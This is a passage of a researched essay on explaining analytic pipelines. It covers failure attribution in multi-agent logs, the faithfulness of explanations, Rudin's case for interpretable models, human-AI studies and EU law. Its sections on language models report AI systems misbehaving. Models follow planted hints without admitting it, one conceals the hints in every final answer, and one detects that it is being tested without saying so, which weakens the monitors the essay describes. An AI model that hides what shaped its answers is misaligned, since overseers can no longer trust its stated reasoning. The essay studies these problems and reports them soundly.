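With medians at (0, 0) and (3, 3), each group has a k-medians cost of 4, for a total of 8. No single cut on one feature separates the groups. One of the best cuts splits the records by whether the first feature is below 1, which moves the record at (2, 0) into the upper group. This raises the total to 10, which is 1.25 times the original.

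The 2020 paper proved that the worst-case price of explainability for k-medians is at most proportional to k. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) lowered this bound to 1 + H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1). The new bound is 2 for two clusters, about 3.1 for five and about 3.8 for ten. An algorithm achieves it on average by picking cut-offs at random and keeping those that separate centres still in the same branch.

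For large k, the bound grows like the natural logarithm of k, and *SpEx* (2025) describes this rate as tight, meaning no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The guarantees for k-means are weaker. The 2020 bound was proportional to k², and *SpEx* cites a later one proportional to k log k.

The quality of the clusters depends on the algorithm that builds the tree. The 2020 paper shows that running k-means and then training a decision tree with a standard algorithm to reproduce its labels can produce clusters with an arbitrarily high value of the k-means objective, which k-means tries to minimize.

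A low price of explainability doesn't make the clusters meaningful. A tree can divide random data neatly, just as k-means can, and a detective learns nothing from a cut on the 212th number of an embedding. The tree also explains only its own groups, so an analyst who uses it to explain the original k-means labels will be wrong about records like the one at (2, 0). *SpEx* notes that more complicated trees can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but they are arguably harder to understand.

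### Which step made an agent fail

AI agents leave long logs in ordinary language, so one way to find a mistake is to have a language model read the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* using Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer real-world questions.

The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The three experts who labelled the logs had to judge this counterfactual mostly by reading. They spent about 84 hours labelling and were uncertain about 15–30% of their labels before discussing them.

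Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using a language model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, to find which agent made a mistake and at which step. Giving the model the whole log at once was best for finding the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Showing it one step at a time until it reported a mistake was best for finding the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods came close to zero.

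Results have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first works out which steps used information from which others, then follows those links forwards and backwards from suspicious steps. In one case, agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the system answered five instead of six at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

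Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, start from the final answer and select earlier steps that are connected to it by handoffs between agents or by repeated names and numbers. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, train a small model on labelled failures to rank the steps by their wording. The table shows each method's best accuracy, except that the CoLFA figures for Who&When come from a test with Claude Sonnet 5.5:

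| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CoLFA | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| DeFA | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| CoLFA | Much longer logs | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| DeFA | Deliberately inserted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| RecordRoute | Deliberately inserted errors | – | 90.9% |
| RecordRoute | Natural failures | – | 27.1% |

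Most of the gain on Who&When seems to come from better use of the model. The same recent model that gave DeFA its best result found the right step only 17.9% of the time when it was simply given the whole log.

The inserted errors come from Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. They therefore know what caused the failure without relying on an expert's judgement. But these runs are easier to search. Duan and colleagues used runs with about six records each, compared with 27 steps in their natural failures, and had far more labelled examples of inserted errors to learn from.

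A method can also score well because errors tend to fall in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that handle customer service for airlines and shops. On three sets of failures, a rule that always blamed the last step was right 67–96% of the time without reading the logs. Most of these agents had given up, so labeling the last step as the error was a convention. In a larger set of 596 failures, replaying the runs confirmed a step that made success impossible in only 11.1%. On Who&When, the best rules of this kind get only about 12–16%, so reading the logs clearly helps the recent methods there.

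Experts may also disagree about what went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 289 logs independently, and the experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert may think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to start by writing code. Kim and colleagues recommend collecting several plausible explanations, which would suit an analyst who still has only a loose story of what happened.

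Analysts also have to decide whether anything went wrong in a run. These tests mostly avoid that problem because they start with a run already known to have failed. In some, the model also receives the correct answer, but analysts would hardly need the pipeline if they had that.

### Steps that leave readable files

Tracing a failure to its cause also depends on what the log contains. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 220 failures, including what each agent received as well as what it produced. Its best method for reading a fixed log found the faulty step in about 30% of cases, but in only 17% when the inputs and the descriptions of the system were removed. Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised its success rate from about 30% to 33%. The inputs matter because an agent's answer can look wrong when the fault was in its instructions, and nobody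 can tell the difference from the answer alone.

Designers can build such information into the workflow. *Interpretable Context Methodology* (Van Clief and McDermott, 2026) organises an agent's task into numbered folders, one for each step. Each folder contains a plain text file that lists what the step should read, do and write. For a video, the agent might save its research in the first folder, write a script from it in the second, and produce the animation in the third. A person can open and correct each file before the next step begins.

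This arrangement makes intermediate results easy to inspect, and a standard version-control program can save every change. It also provides directability, since an analyst can fix an error in the research before it reaches the script. It suits tasks with a fixed order and a person available between steps, but it is awkward when agents have to react to each other quickly or choose their own next step.

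The files in such a pipeline record what the agent read and wrote at each step, but not why the language model left a fact out of the research summary. Van Clief and McDermott therefore overstate their case when they argue that the pipeline leaves nothing to explain because everything in it is visible.

There is still little evidence that people benefit. Van Clief and McDermott draw on conversations with an invited community of 52 users. Of 33 who had used multi-step pipelines, 30 reported editing heavily at the first and last steps and lightly in between. Three people with no coding experience built pipelines that produced ten-minute videos. Van Clief and McDermott acknowledge that they have run no controlled comparison, even to test whether the folders improve the agent's output. Researchers could test whether the files help analysts by planting an error in an early step, giving one group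 the folders and another only the final result, and seeing which group finds it.

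## Whether explanations are accurate and improve judgement

An analyst who finds a fact missing from an agent's research summary can ask the agent why it left the fact out. The agent will give a reason, which may be sensible but unrelated to what the program computed.

Researchers call the quality at stake faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that actually took place. A plausible explanation is one that convinces the person who reads it. Suppose the household with the £150 heating bill asks why the energy company flagged it, and gets one of these answers:

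- The bill is £50 higher than the company's formula predicts for a month that averaged 8°C.
- The bill is £50 higher than the household's bill for the same month last year.

Both statements could be true and both are convincing, but only the first is faithful, because the company's program doesn't use last year's bill. If the household replies that the family was abroad for half of that month last year, the second explanation no longer justifies the flag. The family might then expect the company to withdraw it, but the program would flag the bill again.

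An explanation can accurately reproduce a program's outputs yet misdescribe how the program produces them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the software's scores. That model depended on race, age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS also depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race at all. If its scores vary non-linearly with age, for instance, a linear model can't capture the whole effect of age and may attribute the rest to race, which is correlated with age in the data.

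### Rudin's case for models that explain themselves

Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining black boxes, by which she means models that are too complicated or too secret to follow. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who make high-stakes decisions need to know what a model actually computes.
2. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, nobody would need the first.
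3. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in a tenth of them, the user can't tell which tenth, and so can't trust the explanation or the black box.
4. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so it doesn't have this problem.
5. An interpretable model can usually be as accurate as a black box.
6. So people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

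Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise. Rudin's best evidence comes from data whose columns mean something to people. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the team gained much more by reading the models and correcting the data. In one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

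Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that a simple model can fit the data well. It rests on Breiman's Rashomon Effect, the same effect that made it hard to tell which factors matter. If a great many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one, and Rudin admits that the search can be computationally hard.

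The third premise is too broad. It is true of explanations that stand in for the whole model, but some explanations claim much less. "The company would not have flagged the bill if it had been £20 lower" is exactly right, and it doesn't imitate the model. Rudin separately objects that such counterfactuals don't help people combine the model with information it lacks. For example, COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. A judge who could read the rules would see the omission at once, but might never notice it if told only that one fewer previous arrest would have changed the score.

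### Do simple steps add up to an interpretable pipeline?

Each step of the pump program would meet Rudin's standard of interpretability, but a reader can't tell from any single step that the program flags pumps in two separate ranges. The fourth premise is true of each step but not of the whole chain.

Her argument does apply if "model" means the whole pipeline. With a frozen archive, the rule about the two ranges gives the same flags as the four steps, so it is a faithful explanation and, in line with her second premise, could replace the program. Anyone who read the rule would ask why a pump that heats faster should lose its flag, and would probably choose a single lower limit instead. Rudin found the same advantage in New York, where reading the models exposed false assumptions about the data.

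She proposes a rule that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A vendor could comply at every step and still sell a pipeline that no one can follow. For pipelines, the rule would have to require comparing the final output with that of a simpler alternative on the same cases.

Her point about typing errors applies even more strongly to pipelines. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. Each step in a pipeline also adds settings and reference data that someone can get wrong.

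Analyses of photographs are harder to explain because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin describes neural networks that identify a bird's species by comparing parts of its picture, such as the head or throat, with parts of the training pictures and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones her colleagues built them from. A list of the similar parts shows how the network actually chose the species, though an analyst may still wonder why it rates two throats as similar.

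### Explaining after the fact

Analysts rarely choose the model they use. Someone else buys the software, and the analyst has to answer for its results with whatever explanation it provides. An imperfect explanation can still expose a serious fault. One network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some images and described the equipment, not the patient. Rudin accepts that even an after-the-fact explanation would have revealed this.

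Some explanations can also be tested without examining the model's internals. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked language models for a small edit to a text that would change their own answer, then gave them the edited text to see whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words people had marked as reasons.

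If an edit changes the answer as predicted, the answer depends on the edited words. That may be all an analyst needs to know, even though the original answer may have come about for a different reason than the edit suggests. After-the-fact explanations are easiest to defend when they make predictions like this, because analysts can check them instead of taking them on trust.

### Reasons written by language models

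Most explanations from language models are ordinary prose, which is much harder to check. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes the basic problem. A model gives its answer first, then produces the explanation in a second computation that starts from that answer. Nothing guarantees that the second computation uses whatever produced the answer, and it could construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

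Researchers test explanations by changing a model's input and checking whether the explanation accounts for any change in the output. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence about Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Suppose a model judges this generous, but changes its judgement when researchers insert the word "secretly". A faithful explanation of the new judgement must mention the secrecy.

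In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Young asked each of 498 questions without a hint, then with each of several hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases.

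Young used two methods to decide whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, and three other language models voted on any case where the program found none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrases and votes |
|---|---|---|
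| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's formatting | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

When the hint is a professor's opinion, one method suggests that the reasoning is almost always open about it, and the other suggests that it is open only about half the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that such disagreements are hard to settle because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. The wording of the hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, far above the earlier 39%, and Young thinks this is partly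 because his hints were more explicit.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and these percentages had almost no relation to model size. This is consistent with the finding that larger models propose better edits, because predicting which edit would change an answer is a different task from mentioning an influence without being asked.

Whether the analyst sees the models' working or only their final answers makes a bigger difference. By a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their working and about 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. Brevity could account for some of it, since a final answer leaves out most of the working anyway. In either case, an analyst who sees only the answer loses the information.

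Asking models directly about hints isn't a dependable remedy. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that their reasoning mentioned a planted hint in only 20.7% of trials. That figure isn't comparable with Young's, because Mehta also counted hints that the models ignored, and a faithful explanation needn't mention a hint that had no effect. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, the models answered yes 99.4% of the time, but that is practically a leading question. When told to look for and report hints, models also reported them in 68.2% of questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points.

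Tests of this kind have two further weaknesses. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so a switch to the hinted answer is sometimes just chance. *What Would Falsify It?* notes that when an explanation omits a real influence, the second computation may have used the influence without naming it, or may not have used it at all. Reading more explanations can't distinguish these possibilities, so someone has to examine the model's internal activity.

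### Turning internal activity into text

Written reasoning may reveal less about how newer models reach their answers, which is another reason to examine their internals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Results from 2025 may therefore make the newest models look easier to monitor than they are.

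As a language model works, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. They rewarded the pair when the rebuilt activation was close to the original.

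A good redrawing shows that the description carried the necessary information, but not that every sentence in it was true, since two people who practised together could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had detected that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. They corroborated these findings with other methods.

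Lindsey writes that his team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to uses like this one. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because it only has to flag runs for an investigator to check. An analyst defending a result needs to know whether a particular sentence is true, which these tools can't yet establish.

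### A formula on the screen

A model's full formula is a faithful explanation of its output, so seeing it might help people notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either the formula or only the prediction. Everything else was the same, including the predictions for nearly every flat.

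People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow it any more closely, although on ordinary flats they would have done better simply to accept its predictions. The most revealing case was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high, and people ought to have gone well below it. This table shows how much less they corrected the prediction when they could see the formula, converted from the reported test statistics into standard deviations:

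| Experiment | People compared | Reduction in correction | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 2: Prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.34 | below 0.001 |
| 3: People estimated all the prices before they saw the model | 802 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 4: No warning | 397 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| 4: A warning that the flat was unusual | 403 | 0.00 | 0.996 |

These effects are fairly small, but three of the four experiments found one in the unexpected direction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the flat itself. This would explain why a warning removed the effect, as well as the result of the third experiment, in which everyone had to think about each flat before a model appeared. In the fourth experiment, a difference of about 0.17 remained for an even odder flat despite the warning, but it could easily be due to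 chance.

The workers weren't experts, and all four experiments used the same kind of task. Still, the results support two easy changes to an analyst's software: asking for the analyst's own judgement first, and flagging records unlike those the model was trained on. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the formula until someone asks for it. They don't recommend withholding it entirely, since they had used it themselves to work out which flats the model would get wrong.

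*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested people on a different task, identifying which model was more accurate. The number of features in the explanation made no detectable difference, but the simplest explanation method did best.

### Hundreds of experiments together

The result of a single experiment may depend on its particular task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. But they did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference.

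How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. These results illustrate Bainbridge's objection that the people who most need the computer's help are the least able to check it.

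A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI. It used AI agents to find and read 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The averages were similar, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. This time, however, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

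This may be because a language model's explanation often contains useful material, such as the steps of a calculation, that a list of important features lacks. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may also have differed from those without in their tasks or participants. The association concerned only the gain over people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors made by an AI that outperforms them.

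Checking an explanation also takes work. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) reviewed decades of research and found that automation often shifted people's workload to supervision without reducing it. Overloaded supervisors tend to become complacent. In a spacecraft simulator, for example, operators followed recommendations they hadn't properly assessed and missed failures as a result. Programmers using an early version of the coding assistant Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than those using ordinary autocomplete, apparently because checking the generated code took so much effort.

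### Malware analysts who didn't open the explanation

Professionals with a queue of cases may not read explanations at all. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, followed 11 security analysts at work. A classifier labelled files as malicious, benign or uncertain, and the analysts decided whether each alert deserved further action. Partway through the study, the analysts received a tool that used Shapley values to show the ten features that most influenced the classifier's label.

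The classifier raised 2,834 alerts over the 36 days before the change and the 43 days after it, and the analysts promoted 17 of them for further investigation. They opened the old explanations for two of the nine alerts promoted before the change, and the new ones for two of the eight promoted after it. One of those last two was the only case in which the classifier's verdict was "uncertain".

Nyre-Yu and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy, but they had too few cases to detect one. They also analysed only the promoted alerts, so an explanation that helped someone dismiss a false alarm would not have counted. Only one analyst answered their questionnaire. The pilot is good evidence that these analysts seldom used the explanations, but only weak evidence about how explanations affect people who do use them.

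Analysts neglected the tool partly because it was in a separate program, under a menu that had to be expanded, and some of them had missed the training. More importantly, the classifier was one of several detectors that often gave conflicting results, and the analysts could examine the suspicious file directly. Working out why one detector had produced its result was a slow way to check whether the result was right. The people who maintained the classifier were much more interested, because finding its mistakes was their job. They most wanted to know the classifier's confidence, which the tool didn't show.

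### Why the results conflict

Expertise accounts for part of the disagreement. The flat-price experiments used online workers, and in the 2026 analysis such workers benefited less from AI than other participants. But skill at the task isn't enough to make explanations useful, since the malware analysts were highly skilled and ignored the explanations they were given.

It also matters whether an explanation covers a verdict or the process behind it. The malware tool explained a verdict, which the analysts could check in other ways. The descriptions in the Pan experiment explained a process and corrected a specific misunderstanding about how far the search had gone. A formula for flat prices also explains a process, but people had to work out for themselves that three bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat would make its estimate unreliable. The warning pointed this out. An explanation of the process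 seems to help most when it identifies a limit that affects the case at hand.

How hard an explanation is to check may matter most, although none of these experiments varied this directly. Suppose a program links two burglaries and gives the reason that both reports mention a stolen ladder. An analyst can read the two reports in a few minutes and decide whether the ladder supports the link. If the reason is instead that one number in an embedding contributed 0.3 to the score, the analyst can only accept it or ignore it.

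## Whether a reliable result needs an explanation

An analyst may not need to know why one number in an embedding raised a score if the software is usually right. People rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone knew how it works, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain.

A plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because theory predicted that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, report that several authors think it may be a "lethal prejudice" to put interpretability first in medical AI if this reduces accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues reply that clinicians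 may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. That preference matters to designers, since an accurate tool is useless if nobody will use it, but it doesn't show that a reliable result needs an explanation before anyone should believe it.

### The argument from reliability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept that people can't follow every step of most computer simulations, but argue that people can still be justified in believing the results. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. When a good cup comes from a reliable machine, the next cup is likely to be good too, which isn't the case when a bad machine makes a good cup by luck.

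Durán and Formanek find evidence of reliability in four places: verification and validation, agreement between different models, the past successes and failures of the techniques, and expert knowledge. For a pipeline, the argument might go like this:

1. People are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, even one they can't follow.
2. Tests and experience can show that a pipeline is reliable.
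3. The pipeline that produced this result is the one that people tested.
4. Nothing about this case gives a reason to doubt the result.
5. So the analyst is justified in believing the result without an explanation.

The first premise leaves open which cases count. Suppose a face search system puts the right person first in 950 of 1,000 tests, succeeding with 882 of the 900 clear photographs (98%) but only 68 of the 100 blurred ones. For a picture like the one in Jacksonville, 68% is a better guide than 95%. The success rate for photographs that are both blurred and slanted would be better still, but if the tests included only 12 of them and the system got eight right, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

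The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) uses the same problem to argue that a risk score can be accurate for a group without settling what it means for one member. *A Unifying Perspective* replies that people can choose a prediction method that is accurate for the cases they care about. That is good advice for a designer, who can test blurred photographs before selling the system, but it helps less in court, where the two sides may care about different sets of cases. To choose the right set, an analyst also has to know that blur affects the software.

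The second premise is true of some pipelines, but a high test score isn't enough to establish it. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025), a leading defender of the reliability argument, discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had criminal convictions or were wanted by the police from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, meaning that it would rank a random photograph from the first group above a random one from the second about 95% of the time. When the researchers retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, as it should. Durán still denies that a person's face could justify anyone in believing that they are a criminal. He treats accuracy as only one sign of reliability, along with sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other people.

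The reliability of a police pipeline is also usually harder to measure than that of a drug. A clinical trial records whether patients got better, but a police force seldom learns independently whether the same person committed two burglaries. The force could count convictions as successes, but some of them may have depended on the pipeline's own output.

Agreement between models can make up for some of this. Durán and Formanek describe two very different simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy that agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of the population that caught flu was 5% to 10% larger in one than in the other. The agreement is evidence for the timing of the peak but not for the size of the epidemic, so an analyst should ask whether a pipeline is reliable for the particular claim she wants to make.

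Durán and Formanek add that the methods used to show reliability must be reliable too, and admit that they can't say where this chain of justification ends. In practice, somebody has to be able to explain why the tests were good, but it needn't be the analyst, just as a doctor who prescribes a drug needn't have run its trials.

### When the pipeline or the conditions change

The third premise holds for aspirin, which has the same active ingredient every year. It may not hold for a pipeline, because the owner may refit its model, move a cut-off or add records to its archive. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Copies of a model can also diverge. If two hospitals retrain the same diagnostic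 system on their own patients, a doctor who works at both could enter identical symptoms and get different diagnoses.

Retesting each version helps, but average accuracy can hide changes that matter. Suppose an update raises the number of correct results from 900 to 930 in 1,000 by fixing 50 errors and introducing 20 new ones. The pipeline is more reliable, but an analyst who had learned when to trust the old version has no warning of the new errors. Hatherley cites research in which people and models working together did much worse after an update until users adjusted their expectations.

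Developers could publish a card describing what changed in each update. Hatherley doubts this would be enough, because a card describes the model in general and does not explain why one patient's diagnosis is different. An analyst with a disputed case would probably learn more by running it through both versions of the model, which is possible only if someone kept the old one.

The fourth premise requires the analyst to notice when something is wrong. If a technician moves a pump's thermometer closer to the motor, the readings will rise faster, and the program's good record will be much weaker evidence that its output is correct. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a recent version of the reliability argument, allows for this by treating reliability as a defeasible reason to act on an output, one that other evidence can outweigh. But the analyst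 can take such evidence into account only if she knows about it, and she may not know that the thermometer was moved.

The reliability argument therefore depends on some observability, though much less than a full explanation. Doctors don't know exactly how lithium works, but they regularly measure its concentration in patients' blood because slightly too much is toxic. The equivalent for a pipeline would be a record of which version ran and which conditions it was tested under, with a warning when a case falls outside them. That may be all an analyst needs to follow up a lead. If she has to defend the result to someone who disputes it, she will also need to show why the general record applies to that person.

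### Human experts can't always explain themselves

Defenders of opaque tools reply that people cannot always explain their judgments either. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill without knowing why, and any reasons she gives afterwards may not be the real ones. It seems unfair to reject software for the same failing.

Hatherley considers a version of this objection about model updates, which is that experts also change their minds without telling anyone. He answers that people can respond to questions about the change, that a small update can alter a model's output dramatically, and that one expert affects far fewer decisions than a widely used model. The last point concerns how much harm an error does, which is separate from whether a belief is justified. The first is weaker than it looks, because a person's answers may be rationalisations, much like a language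 model's. But those answers can still include something others can check. For example, a fingerprint examiner can point to the ridges she thinks match, and a second examiner can look at them.

The objection is a good reason to test human experts as strictly as software, on the same cases where possible, but it doesn't justify doing without an explanation when one is available.

### What US intelligence analysts have to show

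For some analysts, their employer's rules partly settle the question. In 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and two years later Congress passed a law that led to Intelligence Community Directive 203. Making accurate judgements is only one of the Directive's nine standards of "analytic tradecraft". Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain uncertainties, consider alternatives, and explain any change in their judgements. An analyst who relies on a black box could be unable to meet most of these standards, even if the black box is highly reliable.

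For example, under the standard on changes, if an updated pipeline ranks a different suspect first, the analyst has to find out whether the evidence changed or only the software did.

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) asks what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine standards. One requires analysts to separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgements. If a surveillance team reported that a suspected spy drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool would have to cite those facts separately from the judgement that he was trying to evade surveillance. The other requires an analysis of alternatives, so the tool would also have to offer another plausible explanation for his driving and show why it was weaker.

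McMahon, a senior intelligence analyst in the US government, thinks AI tools may well be able to present the facts, assumptions and alternatives behind their answers, but he reports no test of such a tool. A tool could also present these perfectly without having used any of them to reach its answer.

He recommends amending the Directive so that analysts who use generative AI must rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The amendment would not cover the large amounts of data that machine learning tools may have sorted beforehand, partly because analysts may not know that a tool sorted it. This is a serious gap for pipelines, where an earlier clustering step may have determined which reports the analyst saw.

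### Why a formula is not an explanation

European law approaches the problem from the perspective of the person a result affects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman known as CK. A phone company had refused her a mobile contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy.

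Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment, but the firm argued that the logic was a trade secret. It had given CK a score and told her that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally. Strangely, by that information her credit was very good. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that she was entitled to more information, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, so she sued again.

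An expert for the second court said CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that are given the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide other scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

The EU Court ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A firm can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result.

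The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to how the assessment worked. A simple account of equal weights isn't enough if the assessment worked in some other way. The Court also said that CK was entitled to an explanation of the difference between the two results. But someone who receives only a short explanation can't easily check it, which is why the expert had asked for much more. The Court left part of that checking to data protection authorities and other courts. If a firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to one of these bodies, which then decides how much the person may see.

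An analyst needs the short explanation to understand the result and the detailed record to verify it. The ruling doesn't entitle her to either, because the right belongs to the person the decision affects and applies to decisions based solely on automated processing.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many in policing and credit scoring:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy and limitations.
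- Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote face recognition system, at least two people normally have to confirm it separately.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

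Article 13 is the closest of these to observability for analysts, though an analyst can interpret an output without being able to trace it. The two-person rule is sensible, but both people could make the same mistake if they see the same unexplained list.

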